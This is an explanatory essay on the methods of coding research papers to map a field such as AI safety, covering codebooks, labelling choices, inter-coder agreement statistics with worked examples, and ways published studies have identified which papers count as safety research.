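# The reliability of coding research papers to map what a subfield contributes

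## What it means to code a research literature

Coding a research literature means sorting its papers into categories by written rules. A coder (a person or a language model) reads each paper, or only its abstract, and labels its type of contribution, its topic, and its findings. A codebook defines the labels and gives rules for doubtful cases. Researchers then count the labels to map the field. The map might show that two thirds of the papers offer new methods and only one in twenty examines a system already in use. A funder could use such a map to find neglected work. Whether the funder should rely on it depends on whether other coders using the same codebook would have reached the same counts, and on whether the labels mean what readers take them to mean.

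### Where the practice comes from

Social scientists developed this way of working, which they called content analysis, and applied it mainly to newspapers, advertising and broadcasts. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, quote Bernard Berelson's 1952 definition of it as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Medical researchers developed the systematic review, in which a team searches for every study of a question using a method set in advance, reads the studies in depth and works out what they show together.

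Software engineers borrowed the mapping study from medicine. Petersen, Feldt and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, described it as a coarser method that takes less effort than a systematic review. It counts the papers in each category without analyzing their results. They noted that such maps were common in medical research, but that software engineering had only one clear example. Shaw (2002), in *What Makes Good Research in Software Engineering?*, had already sorted papers accepted for a large conference by research question, type of result and supporting evidence. She left some papers out because their abstracts did not make the research strategy clear.

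AI researchers adopted both the steps and the categories. *A Decade of Knowledge Graphs in Natural Language Processing* (Schneider, Schopf and colleagues, 2022) followed the 2008 procedure to sort 507 papers on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about things and the relations between them. It adapted its contribution types from a later paper of Shaw's.

Researchers code the AI literature mostly because there is so much of it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of what counts as safety in published research, collected 69,344 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS, one of the ten, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. Nobody reads that much, so anyone who wants to say what AI safety research consists of has to sample, sort and count. Some researchers also code papers to help settle a dispute, such as whether the AI safety and ethics communities work separately.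 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) provides direct evidence on that question by dividing 6,442 papers into pure safety (44.6%), pure ethics (45.9%) and a much smaller mixed group (9.5%).

### From a pile of papers to a map

An invented paper makes the steps easier to follow. Call it *Refusal Tracing*, and suppose that this is its abstract:

> We introduce Refusal Tracing, a method for locating the internal features that lead a language model to decline a request. We release a dataset of 4,000 requests, each with human judgments of whether a model should decline it. When we apply the method to a chatbot in public use, the features weaken as conversations grow longer, which suggests that safety training may not hold over extended use.

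*Refusal Tracing* belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Before the paper can be coded, a search has to find it. Researchers mapping a subfield turn a research question into search terms and run them over databases or conference proceedings. Searching titles and abstracts for "interpretability" would miss *Refusal Tracing*, whose abstract never uses the word, but searching for "safety" would find it. The researchers then screen the results. Petersen and colleagues excluded papers that mentioned their topic only in the general opening sentences of the abstract, and they found no misclassifications from doing so. Screening often continues after coding has begun. The coders for *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents in software, found on closer reading that 135 papers were off topic, including some that seemed to analyse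 privacy policies but were about security policies. They finished with 290 papers.

A codebook gives coders rules for deciding whether a loose label such as "method paper" applies. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used a format with one rule each for inclusion, exclusion and tricky cases. An entry for "method" might read: yes, if the paper offers a procedure that others can apply to their own models; no, if the procedure only serves to produce one result; tricky, if the paper offers several things, in which case go by the main one. To repeat earlier studies, the researchers had to reconstruct most of the codebooks from the published articles because the original teams had not released them. Without the codebook, a reader can see how many items received a label but not what would have disqualified an item.

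Coders then have to learn to use the codebook. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how language researchers run human evaluations, three students trained for three weeks. They coded ten papers independently, discussed the differences one to one with the lead authors, and coded five more. After that, each student received a separate batch every week. This division of work is common, and it means that one person decides most of the labels. The team calculated agreement from the five papers in the last training round, which is weak evidence that the later labels are reliable.

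Suppose two careful coders, Ana and Ben, read *Refusal Tracing*, and Ana labels it a method paper while Ben labels it an analysis. Someone must then adjudicate, or choose the final label. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe two usual ways to do this, majority vote and discussion. Their own project examined how machine learning papers report the labelling of training data. Five students coded the same papers each week and met to discuss their differences, and the team leader decided when they could not agree. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that coders who talk through their doubts while coding will agree more often, but their agreement no longer indicates how outsiders would code from the written instructions alone. A team that wants to measure reliability therefore records each coder's independent labels before any discussion.

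Once Ana and Ben have settled on "method", the count for methods goes up by one, with no record in it that they disagreed. The next step is to interpret the counts. Petersen and colleagues recommend looking for categories with few papers, as signs of gaps that future research could fill. Schneider and colleagues did so. They counted 186 papers offering techniques and 154 offering methods but far fewer offering resources, and concluded that their field lacked new text collections and benchmarks. That may be true, but a low count can also arise because the search missed such papers or because coders put them in another category.

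Some researchers who map a field don't take this last step. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change themselves as they operate, the researchers rated their confidence in where they had placed each of 683 papers. They rated 549 placements low-confidence and warned readers not to treat the resulting figure as evidence of how common anything is in the field. An earlier study by Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, also gives reason for caution. It compared two published maps of research on testing software product lines and found quite a number of differences, both in which papers the two teams included and in how they classified them.

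### Type, topic and finding

Ana and Ben disagree about more than the contribution type. Their coding sheets might look like this:

| The codebook asks | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main contribution? | Method. The abstract opens with it, and the data and the chatbot test support it. | Analysis. The news is about the chatbot, and the method is how the authors got there. |
| What is the topic? | Interpretability | Robustness of safety training |
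| Did the authors find that safety training fails in long conversations? | Yes | Unclear. They measured features, not answers, and wrote "suggests". |

Neither coder has been careless, since the text supports each answer, but each row requires more interpretation than the one before. Communication researchers distinguish manifest content, which lies on the surface of a message, from latent content, which coders must interpret using what they already know. Contribution type is the closest to manifest content, since authors usually announce it with verbs such as "introduce" and "release", and a codebook can require coders to follow those announcements. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (2026), a study of how researchers in human-computer interaction use the word "framework", the coders adopted a principle of "terminological literalism" and took the author's point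 of view. Under such a rule, Ben would have to concede, because *Refusal Tracing* calls its contribution a method.

Coding a paper's topic takes more knowledge, because the coder has to know how the field is divided. The same is true of a study's method when its authors do not name it. To file *Refusal Tracing* under interpretability, Ana has to recognise the search for internal features as interpretability work without seeing that word.

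Coding a finding takes the most judgment, because the coder must pick out the result that matters, decide its direction and judge how firmly the authors assert it. If the codebook also asks whether the evidence supports the claim, the coder is doing something close to peer review. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) distinguishes judgments of kind, magnitude and frequency. Coding a paper's type or topic requires a judgment of kind, and coding a finding usually requires a judgment of magnitude as well.

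The ranking is a tendency, and a codebook can change the order. *Mind the Gap!* assigned its safety and ethics labels by dividing the number of safety keywords in a paper by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed. This requires no inference, but it puts a paper with nine safety keywords and one ethics keyword in the same class as a paper with five of each. By contrast, the word "main" in Ana and Ben's first question makes contribution type much harder to code than it needs to be.

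### One label or several

Their first dispute arises only because the codebook allows one label per paper. Under single-label coding, every paper goes into exactly one category, so the shares add up to 100%, but a paper that makes three contributions is counted for only one. Multi-label coding gives a paper every label that fits. If a subfield had 100 papers, all built like *Refusal Tracing*, Ana's single-label map would show only methods and Ben's would show only analyses. A multi-label map would show 100 methods, 100 datasets and 100 analyses.

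When a paper can have more than one label, the shares can add up to more than 100%, so they don't show how a field divides its effort. For example, *NLP-assisted software testing* (2018) reports that 59 papers, about 88% of the total, contributed methods and 38, about 57%, contributed tools.

*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of language technology research for African languages, coded individual sentences. Its prompt instructs a language model to assign a type to each abstract sentence that describes a contribution. The first sentence of *Refusal Tracing* would count as a new method, the second as a new dataset and the third as new knowledge about models, so Ana and Ben would have little to disagree about. But the scheme ignores the size of each contribution, so a small dataset released on the side counts as much as one that took three years to build.

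Krippendorff objects to multiple labels for a different reason. He wants the categories within a dimension to be mutually exclusive, because coders tend to assign two codes when they are careless or unsure, or when the instructions are ambiguous. Making every type a separate yes-or-no question addresses much of this objection, because coders then have to decide on each label. Many teams combine single and multiple labels. Schneider and colleagues, for example, allowed one label for research type and several for task and contribution.

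### Fixed and inductive codebooks

A fixed codebook takes its categories from an existing scheme before coding starts. Schneider and colleagues used five contribution types: guidelines, method, resource, technique and tool. Under their definitions, a technique performs one specific task, while a method combines several techniques and procedures to reach a goal. *Refusal Tracing* could be coded as either, and its dataset is clearly a resource. But the list has no category for its result about the chatbot, so a map made with that list would not show how many papers report such results, however carefully the coders worked.

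Coders derive the categories of an inductive codebook from the papers. In the study on frameworks, two authors read a random sample of 60 papers, independently noted how each one used the word, merged their notes into six categories and tested these on 90 papers. Such a codebook fits its literature better, but it changes during coding. Petersen and colleagues expected to add, merge and split categories while sorting, which leaves the papers coded first with labels from an outdated version. To correct for this, Geiger and colleagues had at least two people re-examine all 164 of their papers after the rules had changed, but few teams can do that with thousands.

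Language models can now derive the codes too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) instructs a model to read papers on AI risks one at a time and add a code only when a paper's central content falls outside every existing one. The instructions rule out codes as broad as "AI risk" and codes that would fit only one paper. Building a codebook in sequence gives papers read earlier more influence over the categories than papers read later.

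Fixed categories make two maps easier to compare, since two teams working inductively will rarely arrive at the same list. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) combines the two approaches, coding protective measures against the 23 subcategories of an existing taxonomy and handling other material inductively.

### Reliability and validity

Neuendorf (2025), in *Reliability and Validity*, defines reliability as how consistently a procedure gives the same results on repeated trials, which in coding means agreement between coders. Validity is how well the procedure captures the intended concept and nothing else. Random errors, such as a tired coder's slips, threaten reliability, while bias, which is error in a consistent direction, threatens validity.

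For a fair test of reliability, Hayes and Krippendorff require a random or nearly random sample of the material and the kind of coders other teams could also find, who follow the same instructions but work separately. The result is usually a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw agreement for chance.

Coders can pass the test and still label papers wrongly. Suppose Ana and Ben add a rule to code a paper as a method whenever its abstract contains "we introduce" or "we propose". They will now agree on *Refusal Tracing* and every paper like it, but their map will understate how much research examines chatbots in public use. Adding ten more coders with the same rule would only make the wrong answer seem more reliable. The same problem can arise by accident. Geiger and colleagues point out that where definitions are vague or missing, all the coders may misunderstand a category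 in the same way, and no measure of agreement will reveal it.

To catch an error that every coder shares, a team must compare the coders' work with an outside standard. Krippendorff calls agreement with a trusted standard "accuracy" and considers it stronger evidence than agreement between coders. He adds that such standards rarely exist, and that where one does, there is little reason to code more than a small test sample. So he settles for replicability, the agreement of independent coders who follow the same instructions.

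## How agreement between coders is measured, and what the number can hide

When two coders label the same papers independently from the same codebook, the simplest measure of their agreement is percent agreement, the share of papers on which their labels match. If Ana and Ben code 100 papers and differ on 10, they agree on 90%. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, calls percent agreement a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the rest.

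Coders who merely guessed would also agree now and then, and chance-corrected coefficients try to remove that part. Cohen's kappa (κ) and Gwet's AC1 both have the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The top line is how far the coders got beyond chance, and the bottom line is how far they could have got. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

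The difficulty is $P_e$, because nobody observes coders guessing. The psychologist Jacob Cohen estimated it in 1960 from how often each coder uses each label. If Ana answers "yes" for a share $a$ of the papers and Ben for a share $b$, then for a yes-or-no question

$$P_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the coders' pooled labels differ. Alpha works for any number of coders and for papers that some coders skipped. It can also count a large gap on a rating scale as a worse disagreement than a small one. With two coders, it is usually close to κ.

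The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 with a different picture of guessing. Gwet supposed that coders guess on only some papers, and that if nearly all their labels are the same, they are guessing on few. With $K$ possible labels, and $\pi_k$ as the average share of papers that get label $k$,

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

For a yes-or-no question, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "yes" answers. As "yes" becomes rarer, this estimate falls towards zero, while Cohen's rises towards one.

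### Ten disagreements, twice over

Suppose the codebook asks whether each of the 100 papers offers a method and whether it examines a system in public use. On each question, Ana and Ben disagree about 10 papers, with only Ana answering yes for five and only Ben answering yes for the other five.

| | Offers a method | Examines a system in public use |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 1 |
| Only Ana says yes | 5 | 5 |
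| Only Ben says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 89 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 0.90 | 0.17 |

On the method question, each coder says yes to 50 papers. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes on 25% of papers and both say no on another 25%, so $P_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is also 0.50, so AC1 is also 0.80.

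On the public-use question, each coder says yes to only 6 papers. The calculations run as follows:

- For κ, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.
- For α, the bag holds 200 labels, 12 yes and 188 no. Two drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.1134. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.1134 = 0.12.
- For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.89.

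Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ widely for the same 90% observed agreement because expected chance agreement is 89% under Cohen's formula and 11% under Gwet's.

Positive agreement uses only the "yes" labels and does not correct for chance. It is twice the number of papers that both coders labelled "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" labels they gave. Both coders labelled only one paper in the collection "yes", and they gave 12 "yes" labels in total, so positive agreement is 2 / 12 = 0.17.

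Ana's and Ben's maps would each show 6 papers on systems in public use, but only one paper would be on both, so a funder who asked to see the papers would get a mostly different list from each coder. Percent agreement and AC1 are high because both coders rule out the same 89 papers, while kappa, alpha and positive agreement are low because the coders rarely agree on which papers belong in the category. If the map is meant to find neglected work, the rare categories matter most, and a high AC1 does not show that coders agree on which papers belong in them.

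If someone replaced Ben and coded all 100 papers "no" without opening them, they would agree with Ana on 94 papers and reach an AC1 of 0.94, higher than Ben's, but their κ would be exactly 0. That is a good reason not to report AC1 alone. κ also has a weakness with rare labels, because its value depends on very few papers. If one more paper moved from "both no" to "both yes", κ would double to 0.23.

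None of these figures shows whether one coder says yes more often than the other. Suppose Ana had said yes and Ben no on all 10 disputed papers. Ana would count 11 papers on systems in public use and Ben would count 1. Percent agreement, α, AC1 and positive agreement would stay the same, and κ would rise slightly, to 0.15. Readers can see this difference between coders if a team publishes the four counts at the top of the table.

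### A real case of the same split

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they judged it correct, and its evidence only if they also judged it at least marginally significant, so the number of criticisms falls from row to row.

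| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is its evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Switching from κ to AC1 reverses the ranking of the three judgments, and significance goes from the most reliable to by far the least reliable. Kim and colleagues used AC1 as their main measure because the scientists gave most criticisms the same label.

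If both sets of raters used the labels equally often, the published figures suggest that each called the evidence insufficient about 7% of the time, and that their positive agreement on "insufficient" was below 0.2. AC1 is defensible for a study of how good reviews are overall, but such low positive agreement would be a concern in a study counting badly supported criticisms.

### When a paper can have several labels

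In multi-label coding, a paper can have several labels, so two coders can partly agree. For example, *Refusal Tracing*, the invented paper, has a method, a dataset and a finding about a chatbot. Ana labels it method and dataset, while Ben labels it method, dataset and analysis. The Jaccard index is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number of distinct labels chosen by either, which here is 2/3.

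MASI (measuring agreement on set-valued items) multiplies the Jaccard index by a second factor, which is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Leaving out a label therefore counts as a milder disagreement than choosing a different one. Ana and Ben have a Jaccard index of 2/3, and one of their sets contains the other, so their MASI is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. If Ben had chosen method and analysis, the Jaccard index would be 1/3 and MASI would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11.

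Neither measure corrects for chance, but researchers can get a corrected figure by using one minus the overlap as the disagreement in the formula for α. A much more lenient rule counts any shared label as agreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language researchers report human labelling, used this rule to compare a model's lists of labels with human ones. Both of the pairs above would agree completely under it. For a map, it is often more useful to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and report agreement for each, because an average over whole sets can hide a rare label that coders never agree on.

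### Verbal thresholds

Researchers usually translate a coefficient into a word. The most common scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff, who is stricter, asks for an α of at least 0.80 and accepts values from 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. A coefficient of 0.79 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

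The verbal labels also don't show which coefficient was used. On the Landis and Koch scale, the scientists' agreement about evidence in the study of AI reviewers was "slight" when measured by κ and "almost perfect" when measured by AC1. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and points to a proposal to compare a coefficient with those from replications of the same task instead of with a fixed cutoff. The agreement needed also depends on the claim, because a map that reports a large gap between two categories can tolerate more coding errors than one that reports a small change over time.

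### Small overlaps and wide intervals

A team calculates its coefficient from one set of papers, and a different set would have given a different value. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For Ana and Ben's method question, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval for κ of 0.68 to 0.92. For the public-use question, which had the same number of papers and disagreements, the interval is −0.18 to 0.41, so the coders' agreement might be worse than chance or moderately good.

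Suppose they had double-coded only 20 of the 100 papers, chosen at random. Four times out of five, the sample would miss the one paper that both labelled "yes". Kappa for public use would then be zero or negative, or impossible to calculate if neither coder labelled any paper "yes". If the sample did include that paper, kappa would probably be far above 0.11. A small random overlap therefore provides almost no information about agreement in the rare categories, where a reader would look for gaps. A team can reduce the problem by double-coding extra papers from those categories and weighting the results accordingly.

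In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' coding, pairs of coders agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper discussed its annotators' country of origin, but α was −0.05 because hardly any paper did. No coder found an example for political orientation, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the team lists α as 1 by convention. Both values are included in the average of 0.585 used to summarise the reliability of the whole codebook.

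### Agreement with oneself

A coder may not agree even with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* (2023) tested this by having sixteen crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, not much more often than different workers matched each other (66.7%). The study used texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than usual. Even so, some of what looks like a difference of opinion between two coders may come from each coder's own inconsistency.

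Few teams check this kind of agreement. The same study searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which then listed more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported it. Over a quarter of the 56 gave too little information to work out how long the coders had waited before repeating the task. In most of the rest, coders repeated it in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answers.

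The researchers also hoped that the two kinds of agreement together would show why coders differ, but the experiment did not support this. Their idea was that coders who stick to their own labels but disagree with each other might hold different views, while coders who match neither themselves nor each other might be struggling with an ambiguous item. Two experts tried to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but they had trouble agreeing, and their labels did not explain the pattern of agreement among the coders.

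Someone who maps a field alone can check reliability only by recoding a batch of papers after a few weeks. This catches slips and drifting standards, but not errors from misreading a rule the same way both times.

### What happened before the calculation

A coefficient describes the papers and the people that went into it, and both may be unrepresentative of the map.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* uses coders' agreement on the five papers from the last training round as evidence for the reliability of 284 hand-coded papers. Each coder answered 31 closed questions about each of the five papers, giving 155 answers per coder. But each question came up only five times, so one changed answer moves a coder's agreement on that question by 20 percentage points. The team therefore pooled the questions, and acknowledges that pooling masks how much harder some were than others. The paper also gives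 two versions of the result. The description of the method reports a κ of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions and about 0.5 for multiple-choice ones. A sample passage meant to show other researchers how to report such a study gives 0.54 for yes-or-no questions and between 0.25 and 0.3 for multiple-choice ones.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose 61 papers to code by hand and kept 41. They dropped a paper if coders still disagreed after a third attempt about how many labelling tasks it contained, or if at least two coders thought it contained more than three. The published agreement of 79.2% therefore describes papers whose structure was fairly clear, while anyone coding a whole literature also has to handle papers like the third that were dropped.

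*Illusions of the Gold Standard* measured agreement by comparing the student coders' labels with labels agreed on by the two lead authors, who had trained them. The result shows how well the students learned to code as the lead authors did, including any habits missing from the written rules, so it is a poor guide to the agreement another team would reach using the codebook alone. It is still a sensible check for the students' later batches, and a lead author later inspected 105 of the papers that others had coded.

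Some teams report no agreement coefficient because they discuss every disagreement until they settle it. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* accepts this as a reasonable choice. The discussion may well produce better labels, but once a team has overwritten its original labels, nobody can calculate how often the coders first agreed.

When categories are very small, publishing the individual labels can be more useful than any agreement coefficient. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) by how well people understand the risks they test for. They placed 170 among known risks with established tests and 33 among risks that researchers anticipate but don't yet fully understand. Five tested for problems that are familiar from other research but that safety tests tend to overlook, and only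 two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues conclude that investment in finding unforeseen risks is limited. If a second coder moved two benchmarks from the largest group to the smallest, the two coders would still agree on 99% of the collection, but the second coder's smallest group would be twice as large. Yu and colleagues published their coding of each benchmark, so a sceptical reader can look up the two and judge whether others belong with them.

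### What discussion changes

Geiger and colleagues kept unusually good records of how agreement changed over a project. They discussed their differences and revised the codebook during a first round of coding, then recoded all 164 machine-learning papers. The table shows how often everyone who coded a paper independently gave the same answer.

| Question about the paper | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
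| Does it build an original classifier? | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Did people label its training data? | 51.3% | 82.9% |
| Did the authors collect new labels? | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| Did they reuse existing human labels? | 51.1% | 63.4% |
| Who did the labelling? | 44.3% | 79.3% |
| Does it give the number of labellers? | 38.2% | 95.7% |
| Does it describe training for them? | 81.0% | 84.8% |
| What instructions did they have? | 50.1% | 82.9% |
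| Did the authors screen crowdworkers? | 83.7% | 89.0% |
| Did several people label the same items? | 69.3% | 81.7% |
| Does it report their agreement? | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Does it report crowdworkers' pay? | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| Does it link to the dataset? | 82.1% | 86.0% |
| Mean | 66.7% | 84.4% |

The smaller number of coders in the second round, rather than the discussions, could account for much of the rise from 66.7% to 84.4%, and perhaps all of it. Five people coded each paper in the first round and only two or three in the second, and it is much easier for two people to be unanimous than for five. On a question with two possible answers, if five coders are unanimous on 66.7% of papers, two of them picked at random will agree on 80% to 87%, depending on whether the other papers split the five coders three to two or four to one. For three coders the range is 70% to 80%. The coders in the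 second round also had a summary of the first-round labels, which would push agreement up further. Geiger and colleagues caution that the change in the number of coders makes the two rounds harder to compare.

The results for individual questions are more informative than the mean. Agreement on whether a paper gives the number of labellers rose from 38.2% to 95.7%, whereas using fewer coders would alone have raised it to about 75% at most. The team describes its original instructions for that question as imprecise, so the clearer rules probably did help here. Agreement on whether authors had reused existing labels reached only 63.4%. The team had added that question partway through the first round and concluded that it was still ambiguous. The question about crowdworkers' pay had the highest agreement in the first round, but no paper mentioned pay, so the result doesn't show whether the coders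 would have recognised that information if it had been there.

The team's account of its meetings is more informative about discussion than the percentages are. Most disagreements arose because one coder had noticed a passage that the others had missed, and the others changed their answers once they read it. A majority vote would give the wrong label in such cases, because the four coders who missed the passage would outvote the one who found it. Other disagreements came from vague papers or from different readings of the codebook, and some of those led the team to rewrite a rule. Discussion therefore both corrected labels and improved the instructions, though only the improved instructions would help an outside team reach the same labels.

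The reason coders disagree also affects how to interpret a low coefficient. If they differ mainly because they overlook things in long papers, anyone who works alone will undercount a category such as "reports training", and adding a second reader will help correct this. A second reader will not resolve disagreements that arise because the category is vague, and will only add another opinion.

### How often researchers publish these details

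The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues gives the broadest picture of reporting in language research. It covers 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. A language model extracted the details after the team tested it on 41 hand-coded papers. In most of the tasks, people labelled texts or judged model output rather than mapping a literature, but the work is similar, and readers need the same kinds of information about it.

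Papers gave no agreement measure for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) in 2018–2021 and for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) in 2022–2025. Those figures include tasks with a single annotator, where agreement can't be measured, so the true rate of omission is lower. Two smaller reviews counted only papers with several annotators. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found that 51% of its papers reported agreement, and Geiger and colleagues found that 26 of their 37 (70%) did. The rate may be lower in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* because its papers were all evaluations, and the audit found that researchers document their procedure less fully when evaluating a model than when building a dataset.

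Papers reported even less about how the annotators worked. They described some training for 18.7% of tasks. They made usable guidelines available for 34.1% of tasks overall, rising from 20% in the earlier period to 40% in the later one. For about three quarters of tasks, they described no way of resolving disagreements, and that share hardly changed between the two periods.

Even these figures depend on coding. When two people independently judged whether a paper had released guidelines good enough to repeat the work, they agreed on 66.2% of tasks, with an α of 0.33.

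## Deciding which papers belong to AI safety

The choice of which papers to include sets the denominator for every share on the map. *Whose Safety?*, which sorted papers from ten conferences into safety, ethics and other classes, found that 0.8% of its safety papers and 4.8% of its ethics papers drew evidence from deployed systems. A funder asking how much safety research looks at systems in use would get 0.8% from the safety papers alone, or 3.4% if all the ethics papers also counted as safety research, with the same evidence labels in both cases.

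Researchers have decided which papers belong to AI safety by training a classifier on a written definition, by having a language model read abstracts, and by following citations from a list of known papers.

### A written definition and a classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks global research with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI safety has no standard journal or subject category, so the staff wrote their own definition. It covers research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use.

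The definition of AI safety is deliberately broad. It includes research on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring AI systems, and AI systems that coordinate with people. It excludes research agendas and studies of research itself, such as papers that map AI safety. It also excludes most papers on privacy-preserving machine learning and arguments about what fairness ought to mean. Policy papers are less likely to count because they usually deal with incentives to build safe systems rather than how to build them. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* illustrates the range of such a definition, with notable clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias.

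Many of the rules for borderline papers depend on how directly a paper bears on a deployed system. An article arguing that utilitarian ethics is the best theory for AI developers to adopt would probably be excluded, while a paper presenting a method for making a system follow utilitarian values would probably be included. Safety must also be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in a paper about something else isn't enough. When coders can't tell whether a paper belongs, they leave it out. *Refusal Tracing* would very likely be included, since it explains a model's behaviour and examines whether safety training remains effective in use.

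According to ETO's *Documentation* for its article database, staff applied the definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be relevant. Other CSET researchers independently coded 256 of these, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, but the classifier's published scores allow a rough estimate. They imply that about three in ten of its test articles were safety articles. If the double-coded articles had the same mix, and both sets of coders said yes equally often, κ would be about 0.4, which is low for a definition that the staff had already tested and revised several times.

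ETO wanted to cover far more articles than people could read, so it used weak supervision, in which many rough rules vote on each article and a program combines the votes into a provisional label. A rule might vote for "safety" whenever an abstract contains a certain phrase. The staff wrote 83 rules, of which 69 matched words or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and 14 used groups of similar articles. They kept a rule only if at least 74% of its votes matched the human labels. On average, about five rules voted on each article. ETO then trained the final classifier on the provisional labels.

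The 74% is a lower bound for single rules and is little guide to the final classifier's accuracy. Tested against human labels, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a sensitivity of 79.8%. For every 100 true safety articles in the test, it found 80, missed 20 and added 29 that the staff had rejected. Its total of 109 was only 9% too high, although more than a quarter of those articles were wrongly included.

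These rates may not hold outside the test. The classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the test articles that were not about safety. If it did the same across all AI research, it would label at least an eighth of that research as safety, but it labels only about 2%. It must therefore wrongly accept a much smaller share of ordinary AI papers, most of which are easy to rule out. But there are also far more ordinary papers, so the test can't show whether the precision of the published total is above or below 73%.

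ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with annual output growing by 312%. The growth figure is harder to trust because the voting rules used to classify articles could take publication year into account. If the rules treated a recent date as evidence that an article was about safety, because safety work used to be rarer, they would have produced some of the measured growth themselves.

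The counts also change when the definition stays the same. About 30% of those 45,000 articles, or 13,500, had an author at an American organisation. Newer figures from ETO, for 2019 to 2024, give only 11,829. Dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised the number, since American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The most likely explanation is that the database changed its sources and its method of identifying organisations in October 2025. Comparing the two releases directly would therefore suggest a decline in American output that probably didn't occur.

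### A language model reading abstracts

A tracker released in July 2026 covers 55,794 papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its makers gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the title and abstract of every accepted paper from 2019 onwards. The model had to choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, in the sense of frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
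- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

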